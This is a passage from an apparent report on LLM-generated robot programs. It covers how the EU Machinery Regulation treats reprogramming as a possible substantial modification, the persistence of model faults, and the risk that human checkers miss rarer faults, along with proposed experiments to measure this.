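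The standard would not apply to every system in the user studies. It counts laboratories and pharmaceutical workplaces as industrial environments, so it could cover a laboratory arm like Alchemist's. It excludes household products, aids for people with physical impairments, and service robots in places open to the public. It would therefore exclude a feeding robot like SkillComposer's, and it could exclude Cocobo's robot if visitors were present.

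A new robot program can count as a "substantial modification" under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, because the term includes changes made by digital means. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Machinery that reaches the EU market before then must comply with a 2006 directive.

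A change to machinery already on the market or in use is a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

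Moving the cup to a different place on the same table would probably not be a substantial modification, since the manufacturer of a reprogrammable robot installation would expect such changes. But if a user had the arm carry an open blade across a bench where people work, that would probably be a substantial modification if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it required a new light barrier connected to the safety controls.

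Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. They must assess whether the machinery meets the regulation's requirements and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it does, so pressing "approve" would not be enough. The European Union exempts non-professional users who modify their own machinery for their own use, but the exemption would not cover a pharmacist programming a robot at work.

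The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed and built for temporary research use in laboratories. This exclusion might cover some experimental robots in these studies, but is less likely to cover an ordinary commercial arm a laboratory bought for routine work.

An end user's approval could be enough for changes within limits that a qualified person has already validated. For example, the company that installs the robot could fix a maximum speed, a permitted area and a list of objects, with safety controls that the generated program can't alter. The end user would then check the task but wouldn't have to decide whether a new hazard needs a guard. This is an inference from the definitions, and how much validation a change needs would still depend on the installation and its risk assessment.

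RoboCritics does not provide such limits, because users can ignore its warnings. A change that is not a substantial modification can still be unsafe. The regulation also lets EU countries set their own requirements for protecting workers who use machinery.

### Newer models and rarer faults

Most of the user studies used older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo in PRAISE to GPT-4o in RoboCritics. Newer models would probably avoid some of the problems participants had, such as a chat that stopped giving instructions halfway through a task. It is less clear that they would change what people do, such as whether a life scientist opens the code.

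The available measurements from 2026 suggest that faults persist. GPT-6 Astra failed most of Wang and colleagues' hard simulated tasks when it had only the robot's sensors. But those tasks were much harder than pouring from a few cylinders, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would fail on the tasks in the user studies. A direct comparison would require giving the new model the same requests and function libraries that the participants used.

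Workplaces may not use the newest models. Fares and Herbold chose a model that a company can run on its own computer because AKE's code was confidential. Trapero and colleagues also recommend local models, partly to protect manufacturing data. A factory that follows this advice could be using a weaker model than the one in the latest test results.

When a newer model produces fewer faults, people may get worse at noticing them, because they would have less practice and nearly every program they checked would be correct. Trapero and colleagues mention a related risk, that people lose attention when they have too little stimulation. None of the user studies tested whether this happens with generated robot programs.

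A better model can be safer overall even if people check its programs less carefully. Suppose 20% of the old model's programs are faulty and users miss one fault in ten, so 2% of all programs reach the robot with a fault. If only 4% of the new model's programs are faulty, users would have to miss half of the faults for the same share to reach the robot. This calculation counts all faults equally, although a fault that crushes someone's hand is more serious than one that puts a tray in the wrong position.

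An experiment could directly test whether people miss faults more often when faults are rare. Two groups would use the same interface and eventually receive the same seeded fault. A quarter of the earlier programs would have contained a fault for one group, but only one in 50 for the other. If the second group missed the final fault more often, rarity would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with programs from an old and a new model would show whether the new model's faults are also harder to notice.

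Such an experiment needs 59 faulty programs to rule out a miss rate above 5%. If one program in 50 is faulty, participants would have to check about 2,950 programs to encounter that many, which would take 98 hours at two minutes each. A large group could manage this. If one program in 500 is faulty, the checking would take nearly 1,000 hours, and ordinary use at work would be a more realistic source of data.

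None of the user studies describes people using a system for weeks at work. Fares and Herbold tested their model on stored programs, not in production. Companies may have used similar systems for longer without publishing the results.

A useful workplace study would record which checks people made before approving each program and what they corrected later. It would also need an independent review of the programs, since production records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. For example, a robotics engineer and someone experienced in the work the robot does could re-examine a random sample of approved programs every month, without knowing what the original user had found.
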